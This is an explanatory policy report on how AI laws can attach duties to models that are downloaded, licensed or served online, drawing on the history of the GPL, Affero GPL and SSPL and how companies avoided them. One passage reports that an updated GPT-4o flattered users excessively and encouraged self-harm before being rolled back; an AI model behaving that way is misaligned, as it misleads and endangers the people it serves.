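# Writing AI rules that hold whether a model is released or served: lessons from copyleft and online services

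## What are the ways of offering an AI model, and what can a duty attach to?

Some companies that train AI models publish them as files that anyone can download, while others keep the files on their own servers and let users send requests over the internet. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to place duties on these companies, and each law has to say what triggers a duty. If the trigger is handing over a copy of the model, a company that only runs its model as a service has no duty. This report calls that the service gap. The gap first appeared in software licensing, where a condition about sharing source code applied to companies that distributed programs but not to those that ran the same programs online.

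A company offering an AI model can release or keep its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whatever the licence terms. Users reach a hosted model over a network without receiving a copy, often through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model on someone else's servers and get answers back. The developer trains the model, the modifier changes it, usually by fine-tuning (further training on extra data), and the host runs it for users. One company may fill all three roles, or different companies may fill them.

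### One model, six ways

Suppose a fictional company, Marlow, has trained a large language model, M-1, and is deciding how to offer it. Marlow has six options, called deployment modes.

| Deployment mode | Who holds the weights | Who can change or withdraw M-1 | Who sees the logs | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who wants them | Each holder can change their own copy; nobody can withdraw them all | Whoever runs each copy, if they keep logs | The model itself, but not its use |
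| Licensed copy on a customer's servers | Marlow and the customer | The customer, within the contract; Marlow can end the licence | The customer | Very little |
| API | Marlow | Marlow | Marlow, unless it has agreed to keep none | Answers to requests |
| Marlow's own chat application | Marlow | Marlow | Marlow | Answers, as the application's instructions and filters shape them |
| Another company's cloud | Marlow, with a copy on the cloud company's machines | Marlow by contract; the cloud company in practice | The cloud company; Marlow only if the contract says so | Answers to requests |
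| Staff use only | Marlow | Marlow | Marlow | Nothing |

Two earlier scales sort releases by how much access the user gets. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) has six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has seven, including a separate level for APIs that let customers fine-tune the model. For a legal duty, who runs the model matters just as much, and both scales are too coarse on this point. Solaiman's single level for "cloud-based or API access" would cover both M-1 on Marlow's API and M-1 on another company's cloud, though in the second case Marlow may never see a request.

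Marlow permanently gives up control of a model by releasing its weights for download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Such sites can take a model down, which makes copies harder to find, but existing copies keep working. Users can also switch off any filter that Marlow ships with the weights. Most of the remaining checks fall to other companies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assigns customer checks and usage monitoring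 to the distribution platforms and to whoever deploys the model downstream.

In exchange, outsiders can run any test they like on M-1 and look at its internal computations. They also control when their version changes, which *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists among the attractions of open weights for businesses. A tester can therefore repeat last month's experiment on exactly the same model. Outsiders still may not learn how Marlow made the model. Most open-weight developers publish neither the training code nor the training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

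A licensed copy on a customer's servers looks technically similar, since the weights have left the developer's servers, but a contract governs their use. Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), for example, the French developer has no access to the customer's machines or data. Customers who receive weights must keep them confidential, report any leak immediately, and destroy every copy, including customised versions, within seven days of the contract's end. Mistral AI watermarks the copies to trace them. The terms also forbid customers to do "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing", so a company can hold the weights without having permission to probe them for weaknesses. In separate terms for customers' own servers, Mistral AI (2026) reserves the right to a yearly audit and, for subscriptions with a usage limit, asks for quarterly counts of units such as seats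 or pages, which don't include what users asked the model or what it answered.

Control also varies within this mode. Google sells its Gemini models for use inside a customer's own data centre. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions, one in which Google manages the software on the customer's hardware and one that runs fully disconnected on hardware that Google supplies. The product can log every call to the model, but a disconnected site has no network connection for sending those logs to Google.

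With an API, Marlow both develops and hosts the model, so it has nearly every means of controlling it. Shevlane calls this arrangement "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains the term as offering capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Marlow would probably have logs too, though limited ones. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Some customers have negotiated "zero data retention", under which the host stores no content. Even for those customers, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because a statute requires it to report such material.

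Marlow's chat application runs on the same servers as its API, but the two are separate modes because Marlow can withdraw a model from one and keep it in the other. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but left them unchanged, for the time being, in the API (OpenAI, 2026). A rule about "withdrawing a model" would therefore have to specify where the model is withdrawn from. The application also makes it harder for outsiders to examine the model itself, because a tester sees M-1 together with whatever instructions and filters Marlow has added.

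When another company's cloud offers M-1, as Amazon's Bedrock service does, the developer and the host are different companies. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Amazon runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter. Contracts then determine who can read the logs, and those terms can change. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that for every earlier model on the service, that data had stayed with Amazon. By late November, AWS's *Data retention* page stated that Amazon does not share content with model developers, and that Amazon itself carries out the review Anthropic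 requires as a condition of access. So for the same model, the power to read what users had typed moved from developer to host within six months. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, customers eligible for a special safeguards programme are exempt and get zero data retention until the end of 2026.

The last way is to offer the model only to the developer's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization". Marlow's engineers might use M-1 to write code or launch training runs, perhaps in a version that refuses no requests. Internal use doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a product on the market does even without its maker's cooperation, so a regulator knows only what Marlow chooses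 to disclose or is legally required to.

### The four parts of a duty

A legal duty has a trigger (the act or fact that brings it into force), a duty-holder who owes it, a content (what it requires), and an enforcer. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, specified all four. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the trigger was a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a cost of at least $100 million. The duty-holder was the developer, who would have had to produce a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. The enforcer was the state's attorney general, who could have sued for damages.

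Drafters can set the parts separately, and most of the trouble with deployment modes comes from the trigger. If a statute applies when a developer hands over a copy of the weights, Marlow owes the duty when it publishes M-1 or licenses it to a customer, but not for its API, its chat application or use by its own staff. The cloud case is awkward because Marlow has given a copy to the host but not to the people who use the model. If the trigger is instead availability to outside users, five modes count and staff use does not. Kwon and Casper find roughly this position in a proposed federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, whose enforcement begins only on external release.

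A training threshold like the one in SB 1047 avoids the problem, since whether a model crosses it doesn't depend on how the developer later offers the model. But such a threshold can miss capable small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They would rather tie the trigger to the company, for instance to its yearly spending on AI research, and they leave open what a company that meets it should have to do.

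A law can define clearly what triggers a duty and still fail because it gives the duty to the wrong party. If only developers had to report misuse, then in the cloud case the duty would fall on Marlow, while a cloud provider such as Amazon would hold the evidence. Assigning duties is even harder when someone else modifies the model. If a small firm downloads M-1, removes its refusals and runs the result on rented servers, Marlow may not know that the new version exists. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many such stages, across several countries, which makes it hard to say who should be responsible for a harm.

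### The duties at issue

Among the duties a legislature might impose, transparency, evaluation access and incident reporting show the effect of deployment modes well. A transparency duty requires a company to publish information about its model and safety measures, or give it to a regulator. A duty of evaluation access requires the company to let outsiders test the model for capabilities, weaknesses and likely effects, before or after release. Incident reporting requires the company to tell a named body, usually within a deadline, when a model has failed or someone has misused it in a way that could cause harm. Kwon and Casper give the deadline as 15 days under California's SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, both of which became law in 2025.

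The way a model is offered affects some of these duties more than others. Marlow knows how it trained M-1, so it can describe the training in all six modes. A duty to give evaluators access matters least when the weights can be downloaded, because testers can get the model themselves. It matters most when only Marlow's staff use the model, because testers then depend entirely on Marlow. Incidents have to be reported by someone who can see what happened, and in three of the six modes (downloads, customers' servers and another company's cloud) that is normally someone other than Marlow.

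### Why copyleft is relevant, and where the comparison fails

Copyleft is a licence condition that requires anyone who passes on a program, or a changed version of it, to give the recipients its source code (the human-readable text of the program) under the same licence. Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, wrote the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), in 1989. Someone who changes a GPL program and uses it privately does not have to give anyone the source. This rule made sense when nearly everyone who used a program had a copy of it. Then a large part of the industry began to run programs on its own servers and send users only the results, which did not trigger the duty because users received no copy of the program. A later licence, the Affero GPL, tried to fix this by making some use over a network a trigger too.

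This history is useful because it is long and because the repair had opponents with money and lawyers. It offers evidence about how people read a trigger when they would prefer that it did not apply to them. It also shows that a company can escape the duty without acting in bad faith. It can have good commercial reasons to run software as a service and never think about the duty. Similarly, Marlow might keep M-1 on its own servers so that it can withdraw the model later.

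But a licence is a private permission that binds only those who need it, and anyone who dislikes the terms can use a different program or write their own. Marlow built M-1 and needs nobody's licence to run it, so no condition in Marlow's own licence will make Marlow report an incident. A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree to it, and a state can create a regulator with powers to demand documents and impose fines. Under the GPL, the copyright holder is responsible for enforcement. How often companies refused a licence, or how rarely anyone sued, is therefore weak evidence of how well a statute would work. The lessons about how to word triggers apply much better to statutes.

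AI rules also face a tradeoff that copyleft did not. Copyleft was meant to get source code to users, so the problem was companies that withheld it. Publishing an AI model's weights opens the model to inspection but also makes it impossible to recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting disagreement over whether some open-weight models might deserve stricter requirements, such as more testing before release, or exemptions from reporting. A rule can close the service gap and still impose different duties on Marlow depending on whether it publishes M-1 or hosts it.

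## How did online services fall outside the GPL, and how does the Affero GPL reach them?

The GPL has always required people to share source code only when they hand over a copy of the program. When web services first appeared, the current version was the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991), or GPLv2. It covers only copying, distribution and modification: "The act of running the Program is not restricted". Anyone who distributes a changed version must license all of it to the public under the GPL. Anyone who distributes a program in executable form must also supply the source code, or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it. Running a changed version as a service is not distribution, so neither duty applies.

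The Free Software Foundation (FSF) kept this boundary in 2007 and made it explicit in the *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPLv3). Under GPLv3, the duty to provide source code applies to anyone who "conveys" a program. Conveying means "any kind of propagation that enables other parties to make or receive copies", and the definition excludes "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" when no copy is transferred. The service gap had been an accident of timing in 1991, but the drafters of GPLv3 knew about it and wrote it into the definitions because an attempt to close it had failed.

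Around 2000, companies that rented out software over the internet called themselves application service providers, or ASPs, and programmers began to talk of the "ASP loophole". Southern California Linux Expo's *The Affero GPLv3* (2013), the abstract of a talk by the free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn, objects that "It wasn't really a loophole", because the issue hadn't come up when the FSF drafted GPLv2. Still, for online applications, the GPL worked much like a permissive licence, under which anyone may keep their changes secret. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* describes a developer who improves someone else's program and runs the result on a server without ever releasing it, so the original author never sees the new code. The Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero GPL version 3 and the "ASP loophole"* points out that such a developer may also be a competitor, using the author's work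 to run a rival service.

### From the first Affero licence to AGPLv3

Henry Poole, the founder of a web services company called Affero, wanted other companies that built services on Affero's code to share their changes. In 2002 he urged the FSF to close the gap. Kuhn suggested a solution based on the quine, a program that prints its own source code. If a web program had a feature that let users download its source, the licence could forbid anyone to remove it. GPLv2 already had a similar but milder rule that modified interactive programs generally had to display a copyright notice when they started. Kuhn claims the idea as his own, but in *stet and AGPLv3* (Kuhn, 2007) he credits Poole, Stallman, the FSF's lawyer Eben Moglen and a lawyer hired by Poole with contributing to the final text.

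With the FSF's permission, Poole's company published the result in March 2002. Affero Inc.'s *Affero General Public License v1.0 or later* (2002) is GPLv2 with a new section 2(d). The section applied if the program was meant to interact with users over a network and the version received let them request its source. Anyone who modified such a program had to keep that feature and give users an equivalent opportunity to request "immediate transmission by HTTP" of the modified source. Section 2(d) therefore didn't protect an author who forgot to build in a download feature. It also specified one technology, HTTP, the protocol of the web.

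Within days, *Affero GPL. Big loophole?* (Cavalier, 2002), a message to a licensing mailing list, pointed out that section 2(d) required an opportunity to *request* the source but did not require anyone to send it. Cavalier attached a short program that responded to a user's request with a statement that the licence did not require the source to be supplied. A court might well have rejected such a literal reading, but the drafters of the later licence removed the problem by writing "opportunity to receive".

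The FSF first planned to put an Affero clause into GPLv3 itself. By the second draft, of July 2006, it had become optional. Clause 7(b)(4), reproduced in FSFE's *The changes between GPLv2 and draft 2 of GPLv3*, let authors add a term to their own code requiring that users of a modified network program be able to get its source "through the same network session".

In March 2007 the FSF dropped the clause. Brett Smith, who worked there and supported the clause's goal, explained in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service* (Smith, 2007) that it dictated which technology programmers could use. For example, a programmer might change the software to communicate over a protocol such as DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, which isn't well suited to delivering files. Smith also worried that the clause would make GPLv3 compatible with licences containing onerous terms.

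The FSF's official rationale for the third draft puts more weight on political opposition. The FSF had expected commercial users to oppose a mandatory clause, but was surprised when they also opposed an optional one. Software vendors allied to them joined in, as did some free-software developers. Many of these critics thought the clause was too general, since it would have allowed a whole family of Affero-like terms with unpredictable details. Other developers wanted a network condition in GPLv3 itself, and found 7(b)(4) too narrow and "same network session" technically imprecise. The FSF concluded that no redraft could satisfy both groups. A Software Freedom Conservancy guide to copyleft more bluntly attributes the separate licence to the influence of the companies that "deeply opposed" the clause. Smith's technical objection was real, but the eventual text of AGPLv3 shows that better drafting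 could have met it, so the opposition better explains why the network clause ended up in a separate licence.

The FSF released that licence, the GNU Affero General Public License, on 19 November 2007 and numbered it version 3 to match the GPL. Developers may combine code under AGPLv3 with code under GPLv3. Companies that wanted to avoid a network clause could refuse AGPL software by name, which Smith had listed as an advantage of keeping the two licences separate.

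### What section 13 requires

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) is almost identical to GPLv3, including the definition under which network use is not conveying. The difference is one paragraph in section 13. It opens with "Notwithstanding any other provision of this License", which is needed because section 2 otherwise lets people run and change programs without conditions as long as they don't convey them.

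The Affero GPL's requirement for online services applies only if you have modified the program and your version supports remote interaction through a computer network. "Modify" means copying from or adapting the work in a way that requires copyright permission, other than making an exact copy. Changing a few lines of code would normally count, but installing the program unchanged would not.

If both conditions hold, the modified version must "prominently offer" its source to all users who interact with it remotely. The source must be available from a network server, at no charge, through a standard or customary means of copying software. It must include everything needed to generate, install, run and modify the program, apart from standard system components and general-purpose tools. A separate provision, section 5, requires anyone who passes on modified source to license the whole work under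 the AGPL, so users who download the source may reuse it.

The Free Software Foundation's *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3* (2007) explains several of these choices. An earlier draft required the modified version to "give" users the opportunity to get the source. The FSF changed this to "prominently offer" to make clear that not every user had to end up with a copy. It also added the source of GPLv3 libraries to what must be offered, so that nobody could hide their changes in a library. Many commenters feared that "interacting with it remotely" would cover mail servers and web servers as well as web pages with buttons. The FSF replied that it intended this, and argued that a list of covered interactions would go out of date and leave loopholes. Naming a technology had caused problems before, so the drafters described the relationship between user and program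 instead.

Section 13 of the Affero GPL gives users of a service only the program's source, not control over the computer that runs it. The GNU Project acknowledges that users can't learn from the source what other software on the server may be examining or changing their data. Section 13 also gives users no way to check that the server is running the published code.

### Why the duty falls on people who modify

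The preamble to AGPLv3 describes a duty on "the operator of a network server", but section 13 puts the duty on whoever modifies the program. The operator and the modifier are often the same company, but they need not be, and the next section shows how companies have used the difference. Until May 2015, the FSF itself wrongly told readers on its explanatory page that anyone who ran an AGPL program on a server for others had to let them download the source. The correction, recorded in *www/licenses why-affero-gpl.html* (Stallman, 2015), limited this requirement to modified versions.

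The licence could simply have stated that anyone who uses the program to run a network service must offer the source. In *Reading AGPL* (Mitchell, 2021), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, who did not help write the licence, says he strongly suspects that the FSF avoided this because a condition on operating a server would look like a condition on running the program. That would conflict with "freedom 0" in the FSF's list of four essential software freedoms, the freedom to run a program as you wish, for any purpose. The FSF also disliked the idea that copyright should let owners set rules for how people use software.

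Mitchell's other reason is that the FSF and its lawyers had long maintained that the GPL was a pure copyright licence and not a contract. A contract could have imposed a duty on server operators directly, but copyright lets an owner control who changes or publishes a work, and much less clearly who runs it. So the drafters made the rule about operating a service a condition on the right to modify the software. American courts have since enforced the GPL as a contract in some cases, which makes this indirect approach look less necessary now than it did in 2007.

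The licence text fits this account well. Section 2 affirms an "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program", and under section 9 nobody has to accept the licence to run a copy. Legislators do not work under these constraints, and an AI law that copied section 13's trigger would adopt a limitation that came from copyright doctrine and the FSF's own principles.

### Treating network use as distribution

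Lawrence Rosen, then a lawyer for the Open Source Initiative, addressed network use more directly in *The Open Software License 3.0* (2005), or OSL. It defines "External Deployment" as any use or distribution through which the work "may be used by anyone other than You", including as an application over a network. The licensee must treat any External Deployment as a distribution. An earlier wording, reproduced in *Open Source Licensing* (Rosen, 2004), applied this rule only to derivative works, but version 3.0 also applies it to the unmodified original.

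The outcome then depends on what counts as use by someone else. Rosen defended his answer on a mailing list in *External deployment / Otherwise Make Available* (Rosen, 2005). He argued that someone who reads mail on Yahoo's website is using the software on Yahoo's servers, because they direct what it does. If that software were under the OSL, he would expect Yahoo to publish its changes. If IBM ran the same software only for its employees, there would be no External Deployment, even though outsiders sent those employees mail. By Rosen's reasoning, a person who sends a request to M-1 through Marlow's API is using M-1, but use by Marlow's own engineers is not External Deployment. The OSL also counts companies under common control as a single "You", so a subsidiary's staff would be insiders too.

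The *Common Public Attribution License 1.0* (CPAL), associated with the software company Socialtext, borrows the External Deployment definition almost word for word and adds it to the Mozilla Public License, which has a weaker form of copyleft. The CPAL is also clearer than the OSL about who must supply source code. Under the OSL, deployment counts as distribution for the section on licensing terms, but a separate section puts the duty to supply source on the "Licensor". A company that modifies a program plausibly becomes the licensor of its own version, while one that runs the original unchanged does not obviously become a licensor. The CPAL expressly requires whoever deploys the software to make source available, but only for modifications that they created or contributed to. Both licences therefore apply to the deployment of unmodified software, but neither clearly requires a company that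 merely hosts it to supply any source code.

### One blog platform under three licences

Suppose Tern, a fictional company, downloads a blogging platform and runs it for thousands of bloggers and their readers. It builds a spam filter into the platform and gives nobody a copy of the server software. Tern's obligations depend on the licence the platform's author chose.

| What Tern does | GPLv3 | AGPLv3 | OSL 3.0 |
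|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the original platform for the public | No source duty | No source duty | Counts as distribution, but a duty to supply source is unclear |
| Adds the filter and runs the result for the public | No source duty | Must offer the full modified source to bloggers and readers | Must license its version under the OSL and, as Rosen reads it, publish the changes |
| Adds the filter and runs the result for its own staff only | No source duty | Must offer the source to staff who use it remotely, on a literal reading | Not an External Deployment |
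| Gives another company the modified program | Must supply the source | Must supply the source | Must supply the source |

Even under GPLv3, Tern may still have some duties. If any of the platform's code runs in the reader's browser, the browser receives a copy, and the GPL applies to that code as usual. The spam filter stays on the server, so Tern can keep it secret.

Under AGPLv3, Tern could meet its duty by putting a visible link to an archive of the source on every page. A rival blog host could then download the filter and use it, provided that it also followed the AGPL. Tern would have owed nothing if it had not modified the platform, but Mitchell describes how the platform's original author can prepare for that case by building a source link into every page. Tern then shows the link simply by running the program. If Tern deletes the link, it has modified the program, and section 13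 requires it to offer the source.

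## How is the Affero GPL avoided, and what happened when licences were widened?

The simplest way for Tern to avoid the Affero GPL is to run the blogging platform unmodified. Section 13 applies only "if you modify the Program", and nobody seriously disputes what that means. Mitchell's *The Great Open Source Shake-Up* quotes the lawyer Kate Downing, who wrote in 2019 that there is "often no reason" to modify AGPL code. A company that rents out a popular program usually wants it to behave the way customers already expect, so it can build a large business on the program without changing it.

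The other ways to avoid the licence are more contentious. They matter to a company that wants to change the software or add to it while keeping the new code secret.

### One company modifies and another hosts

In *Does the AGPL Work?*, the software engineer Jeff Kaufman (2023) describes how two companies could avoid the licence. Company A modifies an AGPL program, leaves its source link in place, and gives a copy to Company B, which runs it for the public. A has to give B the source because it has handed over a copy. But B has made only "an exact copy", which the licence does not count as modifying, so B does not have to offer its users the source.

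A's version still shows every visitor a link to the source. To hide it, B adds a proxy, a separate program that sits between the server and the visitor's browser and edits pages as they pass. In Kaufman's example, a single filter rule deletes the link. The modified program still offers its source to everyone who contacts it, but no user sees the offer. Kaufman suggests that even a company working alone could use this trick, because section 13 governs what "your modified version" must do, not what other software does to its output.

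The proxy alone looks like a weak defence. A court could easily decide that a link the operator strips from every page does not "prominently offer" anything. Kaufman, who says he is not a lawyer, accepts that courts care about intent. But it is harder to see what B has done wrong when A made the changes.

Section 2 of the AGPL may provide a partial answer. It lets a company send the program to a contractor who makes changes "exclusively on your behalf, under your direction and control". A court might well treat Tern as the modifier if it hired a contractor on those terms to build its spam filter into the platform, but probably not if it bought a finished version from an independent firm. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement.

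The obvious repair is to apply section 13 to anyone who *runs* a modified version, but that would conflict with the FSF's principle that users are free to run a program. In a discussion of the idea on the Linux news site LWN, farnz added that section 9 would have to change too (burki99 and farnz, 2025, *Suprised we aren't seeing more of this*).

### Keeping the private code outside the program

For large companies, the most useful argument is that their own code is a separate program from the licensed one. Suppose Tern writes its spam filter as a separate program, and the blogging platform sends each new comment to the filter over a network connection and gets back a verdict. Tern would have to publish the few lines it might need to add to the platform to make this call, but it would claim that the filter is a different work and can stay secret.

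Mitchell (2018), in *The Copyleft Bust Up*, calls this the "API Loophole". It depends on the definition of "modify", since sending a request to a program does not obviously copy or adapt it. He also describes a "Container Loophole". Companies now often run a service across many machines in containers, which are isolated packages that each hold one program and the libraries it needs. Mitchell says the "Corresponding Source", the AGPL's term for the code that a company must offer, arguably covers only the system on which the program runs, not the other systems that make up the application. In a later comment on *Elastic promises "open"—delivers proprietary*, Mitchell (2021) wrote that the AGPL recognises services as a way to deliver software but not as a way to combine it.

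Dirk Riehle, who writes about the business of open source, thinks the licence covers more than this. In *A plea for an open source cloud copyleft license*, he argues that code which calls an AGPL program has to include the names of that program's functions, and that because those names are under copyright, the licence covers the calling code too. In *What's wrong with the AGPL?*, a mailing-list discussion, Riehle (2024) adds that coverage spreads until it meets a natural boundary such as the file system. He believes Linux kernel developers read GPLv2 the same way. Some companies might try to stop the spread with a "shim", a thin layer that does little more than rename function calls. German lawyers have told Riehle that courts would not accept this, although the largest cloud companies seem to think otherwise.

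Riehle's argument is strongest for code that a programmer builds directly against an AGPL library. It is much weaker for Tern's filter, which contains none of the platform's function names and only answers requests. Riehle concedes that nobody knows whether the AGPL's coverage extends across a container boundary or a command-line interface.

In the same discussion, Richard Fontana (2024) of the software company Red Hat argued that the narrow reading was the intended one. Section 5 of the AGPL lets people put a covered program in an "aggregate" with "separate and independent works" without extending the licence to those works. Fontana holds that this clause strictly limits section 13. He recalls that around 2012 some lawyers read "modify" broadly enough to cover much of the software around an AGPL program. The theory never caught on, because it implied either that the AGPL covered more code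 than the GPL or that nearly everyone had misread the GPL for years.

MongoDB, the database company that later complained loudest about the AGPL's limits, once agreed with him. Matt Wilson (2024), writing in that discussion in a personal capacity, quotes an old blog post in which the company said that applications using its database do not have to be published. To make this clear, MongoDB put its drivers, the small libraries that connect applications to the database, under a permissive licence. The limit is therefore hard to call a drafting error, though people can still disagree about where one program ends and the next begins.

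Kuhn, who helped to invent the network clause, objects to the word "loophole" for a similar reason. In *AGPL "loopholes"* (Kuhn, 2018), he argues that copyleft was never meant to go further than copyright law, so if courts decide that a separately running program is not a derivative work, the AGPL never covered it. He also warns engineers that judges grow suspicious of technical tricks for getting around the law. No court had tested either of Mitchell's arguments at that time, and in 2024 Riehle still thought that getting an answer would mean risking a lawsuit. Mitchell replied to Kuhn (2018) that private settlements and company policies decide most licensing questions because there are so few court cases. Companies can therefore act for years on an argument good enough to make a lawsuit expensive.

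The same reasoning would apply to an AI law that covered only companies that modify a model. A company that hosted M-1 unchanged would have no obligations under it. Another company could change M-1's behaviour considerably with written instructions, search tools and output filters, and argue that it had not modified the model either, because these are all kept outside the weights.

### Buying an exception, or refusing the code

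A company that wants to keep its changes secret can also ask the copyright holder for different terms. Under dual licensing, the owner of a program offers it to everyone under the AGPL and, for a fee, under a commercial licence with no duty to share source. This is lawful because the AGPL binds only those who receive the code from the owner. MongoDB sold its database this way. According to Mitchell, many companies banned AGPL code, often because of its reputation, and then bought commercial licences for the AGPL programs they needed. The bans therefore helped vendors sell licences for programs they also offered free.

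Google has the best-known ban. Its *AGPL Policy* forbids staff to use AGPL code in any product, or to install an AGPL program on a work laptop without permission. Google's reason is that people use Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube over a network, so an engineer who accidentally built AGPL code into one of them might oblige Google to publish the source of the whole product. Google calls the ban "aggressively-broad", and it is broader than section 13 because it makes no exception for unmodified programs. The policy also notes that Google may have alternative licences for some AGPL code. Yahoo's *The AGPL license* sets a similar default but allows rare exceptions.

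In *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, DeVault (2020) suspects that Google publishes the policy to discourage other developers from choosing the AGPL, which would leave more software that Google can use without giving anything back. Fontana takes a milder view, doubting that companies with bans ever believed the broad reading of the licence and noting that others found the AGPL about as easy to comply with as GPLv2. For a company with thousands of engineers, a flat ban may take less work than checking how each team has connected each program.

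Some companies complied with the AGPL instead. Wilson's example is Tencent, a Chinese company that offered a modified MongoDB as a cloud service and published its version on the code-sharing site GitHub. The AGPL had worked properly for anyone who wanted source code to be shared, but a vendor that hoped to sell commercial licences had lost a customer. Wilson thinks vendors began to call the AGPL defective when they found that large companies were willing to follow it.

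### MongoDB's wider licence

According to Fontana, MongoDB first published a statement that its existing licence, the AGPL, somehow extended to everything a company used to provide a MongoDB service. Many developers condemned the statement, and MongoDB backed down. On 16 October 2018, it moved the database to its own Server Side Public License, or SSPL (MongoDB, 2018, *MongoDB Issues New Server Side Public License for MongoDB Community Server*). In its *Server Side Public License FAQ*, MongoDB explains that cloud companies had begun to "test the boundaries" of the AGPL and that it preferred a new licence to a lawsuit.

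The SSPL is GPLv3 with a different section 13, which changes both who has to publish source code and how much they must publish. The duty applies to anyone who makes the functionality of the program, modified or not, available "to third parties as a service". The first two arguments no longer work, because it doesn't matter whether anyone changed the program or who did. The provider must publish the "Service Source Code" to everyone, free of charge and under the SSPL. This covers the program itself and "all programs that you use" to provide it as a service, including management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software. The provider must publish enough "that a user could run an instance of the service".

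MongoDB extended its licence to the programs around the database because cloud companies may do most of their own work there. A company that rents out a database may leave it unmodified and work instead on the software that creates new copies, watches for faults and makes backups. Under the AGPL, those tools were at least arguably separate works. If MongoDB had only dropped the word "modify" from the licence, the cloud company would have had to publish just MongoDB's own code, which anyone could already download.

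How wide the trigger is depends on the user. Eliot Horowitz, then MongoDB's chief technology officer, told reviewers that it was narrower than the AGPL's because it applied only to someone who ran and managed MongoDB for others. If Tern used MongoDB to store its customers' blog posts, he would not expect Tern to publish anything, even if it had modified the database. But the licence also covers any service whose value "entirely or primarily derives" from the program, and whether a service meets that test is a matter of opinion. In February 2019, Horowitz acknowledged that the text might not match what MongoDB had intended.

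The bigger difficulty was that hosts could not comply with the SSPL. Downing (2024) explains that most of her clients license their monitoring, backup or hosting software from other companies and have no right to publish it. She doesn't think they should write their own, since a company that makes accounting software is unlikely to be good at security monitoring. A host that can't publish this software has to buy a commercial licence or stop offering the service. MongoDB, as the copyright holder, did not have to follow the SSPL itself, and it went on selling a hosted version of the database along with proprietary management software.

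### Why the Open Source Initiative did not accept it

MongoDB submitted the SSPL to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves licences that meet its Open Source Definition. Reviewers objected that hosts could not comply and that the licence broke the definition's ninth criterion, which bars licences from restricting other software distributed alongside the program. In November 2018 MongoDB offered a second version. It exempted standard system components, replaced "storage software and hosting software" with the narrower "host orchestration software", and let hosts publish some of the surrounding programs under other open-source licences. In February 2019 MongoDB also proposed a clearer trigger for the publishing requirement.

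Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, replied in the review thread, *Approval*, that MongoDB's changes missed the main problem, which was that the licence tried to "encumber entirely separate programs" that people used together with the database (Perens, 2019). He suggested deleting that language. This would have been hard for MongoDB to accept, because without it the licence would have required cloud companies to release little beyond MongoDB's own code. In March 2019, Horowitz (2019) withdrew the licence from review in the same thread, citing a lack of community consensus. The Open Source Initiative therefore never formally rejected it, though its statement *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* says that MongoDB withdrew the licence once it was clear that it would not be approved. MongoDB's FAQ still reproduces the original section 13, without the changes MongoDB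 offered during the review.

The OSI's later statement relies on another criterion, that anyone may use the program in any field of endeavour. Elastic, a search-software company that had just adopted the SSPL, had said openly that it wanted to stop cloud providers from selling its software as a service. Mitchell thinks the OSI is inconsistent because it approved the GPL, which in his view also discriminates, against companies that keep their code secret. He also points out that the three largest cloud providers were prominent OSI sponsors. But the objection about separate programs doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and MongoDB never found wording that met it.

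### Where users and hosts went

Amazon launched a database called DocumentDB in January 2019, less than three months after the SSPL appeared. In *Introducing Amazon DocumentDB (with MongoDB compatibility)* (2019), AWS promised customers that their existing MongoDB applications, drivers and tools would work with it. Amazon had copied the behaviour of MongoDB's interface without using its database code, so an application could send the same requests and get the same kinds of answers.

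Amazon probably began building DocumentDB while MongoDB was still under the AGPL, not in response to the SSPL as some people thought. RedMonk's *OSS* (2025) argues that even Amazon could not have written, tested and released a database so soon after the licence change. RedMonk, an analyst firm with both AWS and MongoDB as customers, concludes that the AGPL was already enough to keep Amazon away from the code. If so, a network clause can lead a rich company to build a substitute even when its lawyers could probably have found a way to comply.

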